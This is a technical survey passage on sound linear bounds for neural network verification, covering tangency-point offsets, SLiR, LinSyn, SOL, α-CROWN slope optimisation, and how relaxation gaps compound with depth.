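Earlier verifiers that used branch and bound for neural control barrier functions handled only ReLU networks, whose gradients are easier to compute. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extended the linear-bound method to other activation functions. Their calculation has four main steps:

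1. Bound the network's output and every pre-activation in the usual way.
2. Enclose each activation function's derivative between two lines.
3. Work backwards from the last layer, multiplying the bounds for one layer by those for the next. This gives linear bounds on the gradient.
4. Combine the gradient bounds with linear bounds on the system's motion, and check whether the resulting inequality holds over the whole region.

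If the check is inconclusive, the verifier divides the region in two and tries again on each part.

The multiplication in step 3 adds looseness of its own, because a product of two varying quantities is not linear. Suppose p lies in [p₁, p₂] and q lies in [q₁, q₂]. Since p − p₁ and q − q₁ are never negative, neither is their product, and therefore

pq ≥ p₁q + q₁p − p₁q₁.

The upper ends of the ranges give a similar bound, pq ≥ p₂q + q₂p − p₂q₂. Both bounds are McCormick relaxations, and Vertovec and colleagues average them. Averaging the matching upper bounds gives a second plane, parallel to the first, and the gap between the two is half the product of the widths of the ranges. Halving both ranges therefore cuts the gap to a quarter, so a tight range for f′ improves both the lines for f′ and the bounds on every product that contains it.

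They tested the method on six problems with tanh networks, which gave the largest safe sets in their experiments. They compared the method with dReal, a solver that works with the exact nonlinear formulas.

| Layer widths | Regions checked | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timed out |
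| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | N/A |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | N/A |

The linear bounds proved the property over the whole state space in all six problems. They were more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two problems that dReal finished. The comparison tests the whole method, including its use of a graphics processor, so it doesn't measure how much the lines for the derivative contributed. The last row shows that a small network can still need millions of regions.

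A general-purpose verifier can also bound a gradient if the user includes the chain rule in the calculation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN as a general-purpose engine that can bound any nonlinear function the user writes as a graph of operations. However, splitting the derivative into simpler operations may lose information about its shape. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh²z, which never exceeds 1. On [−2, 2], tanh lies between −0.964 and 0.964. If a verifier treats the square as a product of two unrelated numbers in that range, the product can be as low as −0.929, and the upper bound on the derivative becomes 1.929, almost twice the true maximum.

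Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* that loose gradient bounds limit how far existing CROWN-based methods can scale. Their method, LightCROWN, computes tighter bounds by using analytical properties of the activation functions.

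## Tangency points: finding a sound line for a chosen slope

Kern and colleagues avoid the previous section's lists of cases with SLiR (Shifting-based Linear Relaxations), which starts from a slope and calculates the height that makes the line a sound bound. For a smooth function, this height depends only on the curve at the ends of the interval and at the tangency points, where the curve has the same slope as the line.

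### The shifting principle

An upper line mx + b is sound on [l, u] if b is at least f(x) − mx for every x in the interval. The smallest b that works is therefore

b(m) = max of f(x) − mx over [l, u].

The lower line uses the minimum instead. This gives a sound line for every slope, so a verifier can vary m to search for a better bound on the network without a new soundness proof each time.

If f(x) − mx reaches its maximum at a point inside the interval where f is differentiable, its derivative f′(x) − m must be zero there, so the point is a tangency point. The verifier therefore only has to evaluate f(x) − mx at l, at u, and at every tangency point and kink, then take the largest value.

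The calculation is older than SLiR. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) bounded a network by attaching adjustable multipliers to the equations that link its layers. For each neuron with activation function h, their method computes the maximum of μz − λh(z) over the pre-activation interval, where μ and λ are two of the multipliers. If λ is negative, this maximum equals |λ| times b(m) for the slope m = μ/λ. If λ is positive, it gives the offset of the lower line in the same way. They note that the maximum can be computed by formula for the ReLU, tanh and sigmoid.

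### How many tangency points a slope can have

If the interval contains k inflection points and f′ is strictly monotone between neighbouring ones, a slope m has at most k + 1 tangency points. The inflection points divide the interval into k + 1 stretches, and on each stretch f′ only rises or only falls, so it can equal m at most once.

For a given slope, an activation function has at most one more tangency point than it has inflection points. The limit is therefore one for softplus, two for tanh and the sigmoid, and three for GELU, Swish and Mish, although these last three never have more than two. GELU's slope is between −0.129 and 0 to the left of its first inflection point and between 1 and 1.129 to the right of its second, so no slope can have tangency points in both regions. The sine does reach its limit on [0, 4π], where it has three interior inflection points and a slope of 0 gives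 four tangency points, two at peaks and two at troughs.

Only the tangency points on concave stretches of f matter for the upper line, because f(x) − mx can't have an interior maximum where f is strictly convex. Similarly, only those on convex stretches matter for the lower line.

Requiring f′ to be strictly monotone rules out functions with straight pieces. The ReLU, for example, has infinitely many tangency points for m = 0 and m = 1, but checking its kink and the two ends of the interval is enough.

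### Formulas for the tangency points

If a formula solves f′(x) = m, the verifier can compute b(m) exactly, apart from rounding. For the sigmoid, write s for σ(x). The slope is s(1 − s), so a tangency point requires

s² − s + m = 0, which gives s = ½ ± √(¼ − m).

Inverting the sigmoid then gives x = ln(s/(1 − s)). For m = 0.1, x = ±2.06, as in the first section. The slope of tanh is 1 − t², where t = tanh x. Setting this equal to m gives t = ±√(1 − m), so x = artanh t, the inverse hyperbolic tangent of t.

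| Function | Tangency points for slope m | Slopes that have them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sigmoid | ln(s/(1 − s)) with s = ½ ± √(¼ − m) | 0 < m ≤ ¼ |
| Tanh | artanh(±√(1 − m)) | 0 < m ≤ 1 |
| Softplus | ln(m/(1 − m)) | 0 < m < 1 |
| ELU, curved part | ln m | 0 < m < 1 |
| HardSwish, curved part | 3m − 3/2 | −½ < m < 3/2 |
| Sine | ±arccos m + 2πk, k any integer | −1 ≤ m ≤ 1 |

HardSwish approximates Swish with less computation. It is 0 below −3, x above 3, and x(x + 3)/6 in between. The softplus formula follows because softplus's slope is the sigmoid, and Kern and colleagues derive the others.

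The tanh formula in the main text of their paper has arctan where it should have artanh, although the derivation in the appendix is correct. A verifier that used the misprinted formula would be unsound. For m = 0.5 on [−2, 2], arctan gives 0.615 instead of 0.881, and the resulting upper line passes 0.026 below the curve.

### Tanh on [−2, 2] with different slopes

For m = 0.5, the tangency points are artanh(±0.707) = ±0.881. The four candidates for the offset are

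- 0.036 at the left end,
- −0.036 at the right end,
- 0.707 − 0.5 · 0.881 = 0.266 at the positive tangency point,
- −0.266 at the negative one.

The upper line is therefore 0.5x + 0.266, and the lower line is 0.5x − 0.266. The table repeats the upper-line calculation for other slopes. It leaves out the negative tangency point, which lies on the convex part and never gives the largest value.

| Slope m | Value at left end | Value at right end | Positive tangency point | Value there | b(m) |
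| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.964 | 0.964 | none | – | 0.964 |
| 0.3 | −0.364 | 0.364 | 1.210 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | −0.036 | 0.881 | 0.266 | 0.266 |
| 0.5815 | 0.199 | −0.199 | 0.770 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| 0.7 | 0.436 | −0.436 | 0.615 | 0.117 | 0.436 |
| 1 | 1.036 | −1.036 | 0 (inflection point) | 0 | 1.036 |

The midpoint of the interval is 0, so b(m) is also the line's height at the midpoint. This height is smallest at a slope of 0.5815, where the left end and the tangency point give the same intercept. The resulting line is the endpoint tangent from the previous section, but here the verifier can find it without using the fact that tanh is S-shaped.

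The point where the line touches the curve shows which way to adjust the slope. If the line touches to the right of the midpoint, as it does for m = 0.5, tilting it slightly steeper around that point lowers it at the midpoint. If it touches to the left, as it does for m = 0.7, a shallower line is better. For each fixed x, f(x) − mx is a straight line in m, and b(m) is the maximum of these lines, so b(m) is convex and the search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. Kern and colleagues use 100 steps of gradient descent on the slopes to find starting lines that enclose a small area.

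### The sine needs one peak per line

Only one peak of sin x − mx can determine the intercept of a sloping upper line with slope m, as shown in the section on turning points. It is the first peak if m is positive and the last if m is negative.

For m = 0.1 on [0, 4π], the local maxima of sin x − 0.1x are at arccos 0.1 = 1.471 and one period later, at 7.754, with values 0.848 and 0.220, which differ by 0.2π, or about 0.628. The values at the ends are 0 and −1.257, so the first peak gives the upper line's intercept, b(0.1) = 0.848. The last trough, at 11.096, gives the lower line's intercept, −2.105. On [0, 400π], each slope strictly between −1 and 1 has 400 tangency points, but the verifier still evaluates only one of them and the two ends for each line.

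If |m| ≥ 1, sin x − mx is monotonic, so we only need to check the two endpoints of the interval.

### What the number of tangency points affects

If the tangency points are computed exactly, their number affects only the computing time. A line lies above f exactly when it lies above the upper envelope of f, so b(m) is the same for both. A tangency point where f lies below its upper envelope is one more value to check, but it never determines the offset. The smallest possible gap therefore depends only on the envelopes.

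Extra inflection points can greatly complicate a hand-written rule while barely changing the gap between the bounds. On [−1, 1], x² has no inflection points, but x² + 0.001·sin(100x) has 63. By the formula in the previous section, a hand-written rule for the second function would have to consider 2,080 positions of the interval's ends. The added ripple never exceeds 0.001 in magnitude, so each envelope moves by at most 0.001, and the gap at the midpoint stays within 0.002 of the 1.0 for x².

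The method also takes less code. For the one-input functions that both α-CROWN and SLiR support, Kern and colleagues report 1,340 lines of code in α-CROWN and 154 in SLiR.

### When no formula exists

GELU's slope is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the normal density, and no simple formula gives the x at which the slope equals m. Swish and Mish have the same problem. The verifier must therefore use an offset that is guaranteed to be large enough but is only slightly larger than necessary.

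Sampling the curve can't by itself guarantee that a line is sound. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) explains that if nothing limits how fast a function can change, no algorithm can stop and guarantee that it is close to the maximum. A tall, narrow spike could lie between two samples. A method therefore needs either a separate proof or a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that |f(x) − f(y)| never exceeds L·|x − y|. For tanh, L = 1 works, and for GELU, L = 1.13 does.

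Paulsen and Wang use a separate proof. For an upper line, their tool LinSyn works in four steps:

1. Sample the function at evenly spaced points.
2. Use linear programming to find the line with the least area under it that lies on or above every sample.
3. Estimate how far the curve rises above this line between samples, using a fast local search, and raise the line by that amount plus a small margin.
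4. Ask dReal, the solver from the previous section, to prove that the line is sound. If the proof fails, raise the line by another 10⁻⁶ and try again.

The margin in step 3 is 1.2 · 10⁻⁶. Most of it covers errors in the local search, and the rest allows for dReal's tolerance of 10⁻⁷. The procedure typically takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of lines.

LinSyn's example is the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], sampled at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. The best upper line for these four points is 0.204x + 0.511, which passes through the second and third. (The paper gives the coefficients as 0.104 and 0.649, which can't be right because that line is below the sigmoid at 1.5.) Between those two points, the sigmoid is up to 0.016 above the line, so the sound line with this slope is 0.204x + 0.527. At the midpoint of the interval, it is 0.005 above the upper envelope. This excess comes from choosing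 the slope with only four samples, and it is thousands of times larger than the safety margin. More samples reduce it, but LinSyn doesn't guarantee how close its line is to the best one.

### Sampling densely only where the line touches

Biktairov and Deshmukh provide that guarantee with Lipschitz constants. Their method, SOL, divides the interval into cells and samples the function at the centre of each. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the function, and let δ be the distance from a cell's centre to its edge. Between the centre and any other point in the cell, the function can rise by at most Lδ, and the line can fall by at most Lδ because its slope never needs to exceed L. So if the line is at least 2Lδ above the sample at the centre, it never falls below the curve within the cell.

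Near a point where the line touches the curve, this test needs extremely small cells. With GELU on an interval of width 4 and an allowed excess area ε of 10⁻⁵, a uniform grid would need about 1.8 million of them. SOL therefore also uses a Lipschitz constant for the slope, L₂. A cell passes if the gap at its centre is at least

|f′(x) − a|·δ + ½·L₂·δ²,

where x is the centre and a is the slope of the line. At a touching point the first term vanishes, and for GELU the remaining term is small enough once δ is about 0.0025. This is more than 2,000 times the δ that the uniform grid needs.

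SOL starts with a few large cells and finds the best line for the samples. It then halves every cell where the gap is more than ε/w below what the test requires, and repeats both steps until no such cell remains. Finally, it raises the line by ε/w, which makes it sound. The line for the samples can't enclose more area than the best sound line, because it only has to stay above the sampled points, so the raised line's area exceeds the minimum by at most ε.

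In each round, SOL uses bisection to find the best line for a set of samples. It picks a trial height for the line at the midpoint. Each sample to the left of the midpoint then sets a maximum slope, and each sample to the right sets a minimum. If some slope satisfies all of these limits, SOL tries a lower height; otherwise, it tries a higher one. On sets of 500 points, bisection was clearly faster than two general-purpose linear-programming libraries.

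On 1,000 random intervals for each of GELU, LogLog and Swish, SOL's average running time grew roughly with the square of log(1/ε). At ε = 10⁻⁵, SOL took a third of the time LinSyn did, and its lines were ten times closer to the optimum. The worst case is a straight-line function, because the bound touches it everywhere and SOL has to make every cell small.

### One envelope for all slopes

LinSyn and SOL each return one line per neuron. A verifier that adjusts its slopes needs a new offset for every neuron after every adjustment, and running either method that often would take too long. SLiR does the difficult part of finding these offsets once, before the adjustments begin.

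For each layer, SLiR takes a range that covers all the neurons' pre-activation intervals and replaces the curve over that range with connected straight segments. It makes each segment as long as it can while keeping the error to about 10⁻⁴. By the earlier w²·|f″|/8 formula, segments can be about 0.03 long where GELU bends most, and much longer where it is nearly straight. SLiR then raises each segment until it is certainly above the curve, and lowers a copy until it is certainly below.

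To find the offset for a slope m, SLiR computes the highest value of each segment minus mx and takes the largest. The highest value is at the segment's right end if its slope is greater than m, and at the left end otherwise, so SLiR checks only one end per segment. If the raising step is also accurate to 10⁻⁴, the offset is at most about 2 · 10⁻⁴ too high.

| Method | Slopes | Excess height for the chosen slope |
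| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact tangency points | any | none, apart from rounding |
| LinSyn | one per line, from samples | about 10⁻⁶ |
| SOL | one per line, near-optimal | at most ε/w, or 2.5 · 10⁻⁶ for ε = 10⁻⁵ and w = 4 |
| SLiR, straight segments | any | about 2 · 10⁻⁴ at most |

Even SLiR's excess is negligible on wide intervals, but it can be a large fraction of the gap on narrow ones. Its two lines together can add at most 0.0004 to the gap. Tanh's midpoint gap on [−2, 2] is 0.398, about a thousand times that amount, while GELU's gap on [−0.05, 0.05] is only 0.001.

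### Raising a segment safely

To raise each segment, SLiR needs an upper bound on the maximum of g(x) = f(x) − γx, where γ is the segment's slope. It uses a method that Piyavskii and Shubert published in 1972. If L is a Lipschitz constant for g, then g can climb no faster than L in either direction from any sample. Lines drawn from the samples at slopes ±L therefore form a sawtooth that g can't rise above. The method evaluates g under the highest peak, which replaces that peak with two lower ones, and repeats. Both new peaks have a height halfway between the old peak's height and the new value of g.

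Take tanh x − 0.5x on [−2, 2] again, whose maximum is 0.266. Its slope stays between −0.5 and 0.5, so L = 0.5.

- The two ends give a single tooth of height 1.000.
- Evaluating the function under it, at −0.072, gives −0.036 and leaves two teeth of height 0.482.
- The left tooth hides nothing. The value under it is −0.249, so its replacements are only 0.116 high.
- Under the right tooth, at 0.964, the value is 0.264, and the replacements are 0.373 high.

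After five evaluations, the maximum must lie between 0.264 and 0.373. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) shows that the highest tooth is always a sound upper bound, so the method can stop at any time. SLiR stops when the highest tooth is within 10⁻⁴ of the value under it, or after 1,000 steps.

Bouttier and colleagues quote a 1991 result by Hansen and colleagues on how long this takes. To reach an accuracy of ε, the number of steps is at most proportional to the integral of

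1 / (max g − g(x) + ε)

over the interval. Points where g is far below its maximum add little to the integral. Points close to the maximum add a lot, so without a formula, several tangency points that nearly tie can make the search longer. For a single rounded peak, the integral grows like 1/√ε, so an accuracy 100 times finer costs about ten times as many steps.

A straight stretch takes the most steps, as it did for SOL. GELU is almost exactly x between 5 and 10, so when the chosen slope γ is 1, g is almost constant there and every point is close to the maximum. L for g is usually set to the constant for f plus |γ|, which is 2.13 here. With that value, reaching 10⁻⁴ would take about 53,000 teeth, far beyond the limit of 1,000 steps.

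Kern and colleagues make two changes that help. They use a separate Lipschitz constant for each part of the range, and they bound the rise of f before subtracting γx exactly. When γ = 1 and the local constant is almost exactly 1, the resulting bound on f(x) − γx is nearly flat to the right of any sample, so it is tight immediately. In tests on six MNIST networks, each with 100 images and a different activation function, the two changes raised the total number of verified images only from 356 to 360. They also reduced the time needed to produce the starting lines for every network, with the largest reduction, from 615 to 270 seconds, for the LogLog network.

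### Exact and approximate offsets compared

The sigmoid, tanh and ELU have formulas for their tangency points, so Kern and colleagues could run SLiR with and without those formulas. They used networks with six layers of 500 neurons and the same 100 MNIST images each time. The table gives the number of images verified with the starting lines, the number verified after 20 steps of slope adjustment, and the total time for the run with adjustment.

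| Method | Sigmoid | Tanh | ELU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α-CROWN | 27, then 33 (3,185 s) | 10, then 20 (3,579 s) | not supported |
| SLiR, straight segments | 29, then 31 (5,942 s) | 16, then 21 (11,364 s) | 62, then 64 (7,137 s) |
| SLiR, exact tangency points | 29, then 33 (4,966 s) | 16, then 21 (4,953 s) | 62, then 64 (4,730 s) |

Using exact tangency points verified two more sigmoid images and did not change the other counts. The small excess in each offset can build up over six layers, which may explain the two images, but two images out of 100 is weak evidence. The effect on time is much clearer. The exact version took about the same time on all three networks, while the version with segments took more than twice as long on tanh because it checks every segment in each neuron's interval.

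SLiR's starting lines verified more images than α-CROWN's hand-written ones, but the advantage almost disappeared after adjustment. α-CROWN was also faster on both networks it supports.

### Which slopes are worth trying

Every slope gives a sound line, but many of those lines are useless because another sound line is tighter. For tanh on [−2, 2], the upper line of slope 0.7 touches the curve only at the left end. The line of slope 0.5815 through the same point is also sound, and it is lower everywhere else on the interval. The flat line at 0.964 touches the curve only at the right end, and the tangent there, with slope 0.071, is lower everywhere else. The useful upper slopes for this interval are therefore those between 0.071 and 0.5815, which are exactly the slopes of the upper envelope.

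Kern and colleagues' result about the envelope's steepest and shallowest parts, described earlier, shows that this holds in general. The range of useful slopes can be much narrower than the range of slopes on the curve itself.

| Function on [−2, 2] | Slopes of the curve | Useful upper slopes | Useful lower slopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0 to 1 | 0.5 only | 0 to 1 |
| GELU | −0.129 to 1.129 | 0.5 only | −0.116 to 1.116 |
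| LiSHT | −1.200 to 1.200 | 0 only | −1.167 to 1.167 |
| Tanh | 0.071 to 1 | 0.071 to 0.582 | 0.071 to 0.582 |
| LogLog | 0.005 to 0.368 | 0.005 to 0.274 | 0.118 to 0.231 |

If the upper envelope is a single chord, as it is for the first three functions, the upper line has only one useful slope.

SLiR estimates each range from the envelope of a set of points on the curve. An error in the range can loosen the bounds but can't make them unsound, because SLiR computes a sound offset for whatever slope it uses. It has to recalculate the ranges at every step, since the pre-activation intervals can shrink as the bounds improve.

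Narrow ranges also make gradient descent unstable. In the LogLog example mentioned earlier, the useful slopes run from 0.0571 to 0.1248, a range only 0.068 wide. A change of 0.05 in the slope crosses about three-quarters of it, whereas for the ReLU's lower line the same change covers a twentieth of the range. When Kern and colleagues adjusted the slopes of an AtanSq network without any limits, the bounds became sharply worse after the first step. SLiR therefore adjusts a different number, θ, and converts it to a slope:

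slope = a_min + (a_max − a_min)·σ(θ),

where a_min and a_max are the ends of the useful range. The sigmoid keeps the slope inside the range, and the same change in θ has a smaller effect when the range is narrow.

They tested both ideas on the six MNIST networks. One variant allowed any slope the curve has on the interval. Another kept the useful range but adjusted the slope directly instead of through θ. The table gives the number of images verified with the starting lines and after adjustment.

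| Activation | Full SLiR | Any slope of the curve | Slope adjusted directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AtanSq | 18, then 25 | 18, then 22 | 18, then 22 |
| GELU | 72, then 75 | 72, then 74 | 72, then 74 |
| LiSHT | 81, then 86 | 74, then 79 | 81, then 86 |
| LogLog | 23, then 32 | 23, then 25 | 23, then 24 |
| Mish | 63, then 66 | 63, then 64 | 63, then 64 |
| Swish | 76, then 76 | 76, then 76 | 76, then 76 |

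LogLog depends most on both ideas. Adjustment gained nine images with full SLiR, but only two with the wider range and one without θ. LiSHT lost seven images with the wider range, but it lost them before adjustment began, and adjustment gained five with either range. The useful range therefore mainly improves LiSHT's starting lines. The differences for GELU and Mish are too small to mean much with 100 images per network. Allowing any slope of the curve also reduced the total running time by about 30%, because the verifier no longer had to compute envelopes.

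## Why the tightest lines for one neuron may not be best for the network

A verifier can find a sound line for any slope, so it has to choose a slope. The least-area line is the tightest for a neuron considered alone, but a line that encloses more area can give a better bound, depending on how the rest of the network uses that neuron's output.

Suppose a network outputs x² − x for an input x between −1 and 1, with x² as its activation function and a direct connection that subtracts the input. The output's true minimum is −0.25, at x = 0.5. To bound the output from below, the verifier needs a line that never goes above x² on this interval.

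- The least-area lower line is y = 0, the tangent at the midpoint. It gives x² − x ≥ −x, which can be as low as −1.
- The tangent of slope 1 is y = x − 0.25. It gives x² − x ≥ −0.25, which is exact.

The first line encloses an area of 2 with the upper line y = 1, and the second encloses an area of 2.5. The second line still gives the better bound because its slope cancels the −x term.

For any slope m between −2 and 2, the lower line is mx − m²/4, and the bound on x² − x is −|m − 1| − m²/4. The slope that remains after the cancellation, m − 1, lowers the bound by |m − 1|, and tilting the line lowers it by another m²/4. If the network adds x instead of subtracting it, the best slope is −1.

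| Slope of the lower line | Bound on x² − x | Bound on x² + x | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −2.25 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| 0 (least area) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.56 | −1.56 | −1.06 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −2.25 | −1.25 |

The least-area line is never the best choice for either output, but it is the best on average. It is therefore a sensible choice when the verifier has to pick a line before the output to be bound is specified.

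### Tightness for the whole network

Zhang, Wu and colleagues define tightness by the bounds on the network's output instead. A set of lines is network-wise tightest if, for every output, no other set gives a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound. They prove that a tighter set, in this sense, can be used to verify robustness whenever a looser one can.

No single set of lines may be best for every output of a network. For example, if a network outputs both x² − x and x² + x, no single lower line for x² is best for both. A verifier can avoid this problem by choosing separate lines for each output.

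Their earlier example with two sigmoid neurons shows that the best lines can differ even within one bound. The output is 7σ(q) − σ(p), where p = x₁ + x₂, q = x₁ − x₂, and the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. A lower bound on the output needs a lower line for σ(q) and an upper line for σ(p).

| Lower line for σ(q) | Upper line for σ(p) | Lower bound on the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least area | Tangent at the right end | −0.219 |
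| Least area | Least area | −0.075 |
| Tangent at the left end | Tangent at the right end | 0.164 |
| Tangent at the left end | Least area | 0.307 |

(The published bounds for the second and third rows, −0.079 and 0.177, come from rounded coefficients.)

The weight of 7 makes q the more important term, so the last step of back-substitution sets x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1. At that point, q is −2, the left end of its interval, and p is 0, the midpoint of its own. The lower line for σ(q) therefore has to be tight at the left end, and the upper line for σ(p) has to be tight in the middle, as it is under the least-area rule. The best bound, 0.307, is close to the true minimum of 0.334. No rule that treats both neurons the same way produces this combination.

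The same effect may explain why neither VeriNet's midpoint tangents nor DeepCert's parallel tangents were better on all 20 sigmoid networks in the earlier comparison. Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared the intervals the two tools computed at each layer of two networks with five hidden layers. On the network where VeriNet certified larger perturbations, its intervals were mostly narrower than DeepCert's. On the other network, DeepCert certified larger perturbations, and VeriNet's intervals became wider relative to DeepCert's from layer to layer.

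### Why the best lines are hard to find

With one hidden layer, finding the best slopes is a convex problem. The pre-activation intervals come directly from the inputs, so they don't depend on the slopes. The final coefficients are linear in the slopes, and the amount each offset loosens the bound is convex, as the previous section showed. A gradient search therefore can't get stuck at a poor local optimum. Zhang, Wu and colleagues used such a search to find the bound of 0.307.

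With two or more hidden layers, the slopes of different layers multiply each other. If each layer has one neuron, with slopes a₁ and a₂, the coefficient on the input is a₁a₂. This product is not convex, because it is 0 at the slope pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) but 0.25 halfway between them. It is not concave either, because halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1) it is 0.25, which is less than 0.5, the average of its values at the ends. A gradient search can therefore stop at a local optimum. The slopes in early layers also change the intervals in later layers, which changes the lines that are sound there. Zhang, Wu and colleagues cite a proof that even finding the best lines for each neuron separately is a non-convex problem.

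The best lines are easy to find in one special case, when all weights after the first layer are non-negative and each input's first-layer weights share a sign. All pre-activations then reach their upper ends at the same input. In this case, for an increasing S-shaped function, the best upper line meets the curve at the right end, and the best lower line meets it at the left end. If the two-sigmoid network's negative weights become positive, these lines give the exact output range, 1.430 to 10.570.

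Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested this rule on networks with non-negative weights. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, it certified perturbations of 0.0091 on average, compared with 0.0071 for both VeriNet and DeepCert. On a six-layer convolutional network, it averaged 0.0968, compared with 0.0778 for VeriNet and 0.0788 for DeepCert. Minimizing area can therefore be the wrong goal when the signs of the weights are known in advance, but most networks have weights of both signs.

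### How much least-area lines lose in practice

Experiments by Kern and colleagues suggest that least-area lines usually work almost as well as adjusted ones. Across six MNIST networks with 100 images each, SLiR verified 333 images in total with its small-area starting lines and 360 with the adjusted lines. Across six CIFAR-10 networks, the totals were 103 and 108. The starting lines accounted for more than 90% of the successes on both datasets.

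Adjustment made the total running time about 8.5 times as long on MNIST and 33 times as long on CIFAR-10.

The adjustment resolved only 27 of the 205 MNIST images and 5 of the 232 CIFAR-10 images that the starting lines had left open. An attack found no counterexample for 538 of the MNIST images and 335 of the CIFAR-10 images, but it may have missed some, so these totals are only upper limits on what any verifier could prove.

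### How α-CROWN adjusts the lines

α-CROWN gives each adjustable line a parameter, such as its slope or the point where it touches the curve. It then uses gradient descent on all the parameters together:

1. Run back-substitution with the current lines.
2. Compute how the final bound changes with each parameter.
3. Move every parameter a small step in the direction that improves the bound.
4. Repeat.

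The verifier minimises the upper bound on the largest violation, v*. In the formulation of Kern and colleagues, a verifier proving several properties minimises the sum of the properties' bounds. Every parameter setting gives sound lines, so the verifier can stop after any step.

For x² − x, the bound improves at a rate of 1 − m/2 while the slope m is below 1. With a step size of 0.5, the slope goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.875 and 1.156. The corresponding bounds are −1, −0.563, −0.316 and −0.490. The third step overshoots the best slope, so the verifier should keep the best bound found so far.

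This search covers a wider range of slopes when the function is strongly curved and the interval is wide. If the function is convex, the useful slopes for its lower line run from f′(l) to f′(u), a range whose length is the interval's width times the average second derivative. For x², the range is −2 to 2 on [−1, 1], but only −0.2 to 0.2 on [−0.1, 0.1].

As the range narrows, the possible gain shrinks with the square of the range's width, as the midpoint gap G does. On [−h, h], the least-area line gives a lower bound of −h² on x² − hx, while the best line gives −h²/4. The gain is therefore 3h²/4, which is 0.75 for h = 1 and 0.0075 for h = 0.1.

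Kern and colleagues suggest this could be why adjustment helped more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10, and suspect the pre-activation intervals were wider on MNIST. They don't report the widths, and the networks also differ in size and training data, so the explanation remains untested.

### How gaps compound with depth

Loose lines in one layer widen the intervals in the next, which makes the gaps between the lines there larger. For example, the least-area lines for x² on [l, u] are the chord and the midpoint tangent, which both have slope l + u and are w²/4 apart everywhere, where w = u − l.

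Let the input x lie in [0.5, 1.5], and apply the function twice, so that the network computes x⁴.

1. **First layer.** The lines for x² are 2x − 0.75 and 2x − 1, which are 0.25 apart. They give the range [0, 2.25], although the true range is [0.25, 2.25].
2. **Second layer.** The interval is now 2.25 wide instead of 2. Its lines have slope 2.25, and their gap is 2.25²/4 = 1.27. With the true range it would be 1.
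3. **Back-substitution.** The second layer's slope multiplies the first layer's gap. The final lines are therefore 2.25 · 0.25 + 1.27 = 1.83 apart.

The resulting bounds on x⁴ are −1.27 and 5.06. The upper bound is exact, but the true minimum is 0.06. With these bounds, a third squaring would have a gap of 10.0, compared with 6.25 for the true range. The earlier layers increase the gap by 27% in the second layer and by 60% in the third.

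| Input interval | First gap | Computed interval for x² | Second gap | Distance between the final lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [0.75, 1.25] | 0.0625 | [0.5, 1.5625] | 0.282 | 0.411 |
| [0.5, 1.5] | 0.25 | [0, 2.25] | 1.27 | 1.83 |
| [0, 2] | 1 | [−1, 4] | 6.25 | 9.25 |

Each doubling of the input width multiplies the first gap by exactly four. The distance between the final lines grows faster, by a factor of 4.4 and then 5.1, because the second interval more than doubles.

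This rapid growth depends on the activation function's shape, since the gaps of tanh and the ReLU grow more slowly on wide intervals.

*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) proves a general version of the calculation in step 3. If every neuron uses parallel lines, the error in the network's bound is at most a weighted sum of the gaps in all the layers, where the weights are the absolute values of the back-substitution coefficients. In the x⁴ example, this limit is 1.83 and the actual error in the lower bound is 1.33.

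The network's weights can matter more than its depth. Tang considers ReLU networks with d neurons per layer and every weight equal to 1/dᵖ, so each layer multiplies an existing error by d^(1−p). With 100 neurons per layer, the error shrinks tenfold per layer for p = 1.5 and grows tenfold for p = 0.5. Only the first layer's lines are loose in these networks, because the positive weights keep every later pre-activation non-negative, where the lines match the ReLU exactly.

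In the same networks, continuing back-substitution through more layers can make a bound worse. The first layer's lower lines can fall below zero, even though a ReLU's output is never negative. Stopping back-substitution at the second layer and using constant bounds on the first layer's outputs avoids this error. Tang proves that the difference between the two resulting bounds can be arbitrarily large.

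A verifier can limit compounding by keeping whichever bound is tighter at each neuron, as Tang's method does. In the x⁴ example, constant bounds give the exact range of x² on [0.5, 1.5], which narrows the gap between the final lines from 1.83 to 1.63.

*DualApp* (2022) deals with overestimated intervals by also computing an underestimate of each neuron's input range. It uses the underestimate to place the lines closer to the values the neuron actually produces, while keeping them sound over the whole overestimated interval.

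### The convex relaxation barrier

If the verifier treats each neuron separately, there is a limit to how tight a bound even the best lines can give. Every sound line lies on or outside the envelopes, so with fixed pre-activation intervals, no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than the full envelopes do. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* calls this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

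The paper proves that the barrier also applies to the multiplier method of Dvijotham and colleagues, described in the previous section, which works with the activation function itself instead of drawing lines. For networks with ReLU, ELU, sigmoid, tanh or polynomial activations, the method's best bound is exactly the one that the envelopes give.

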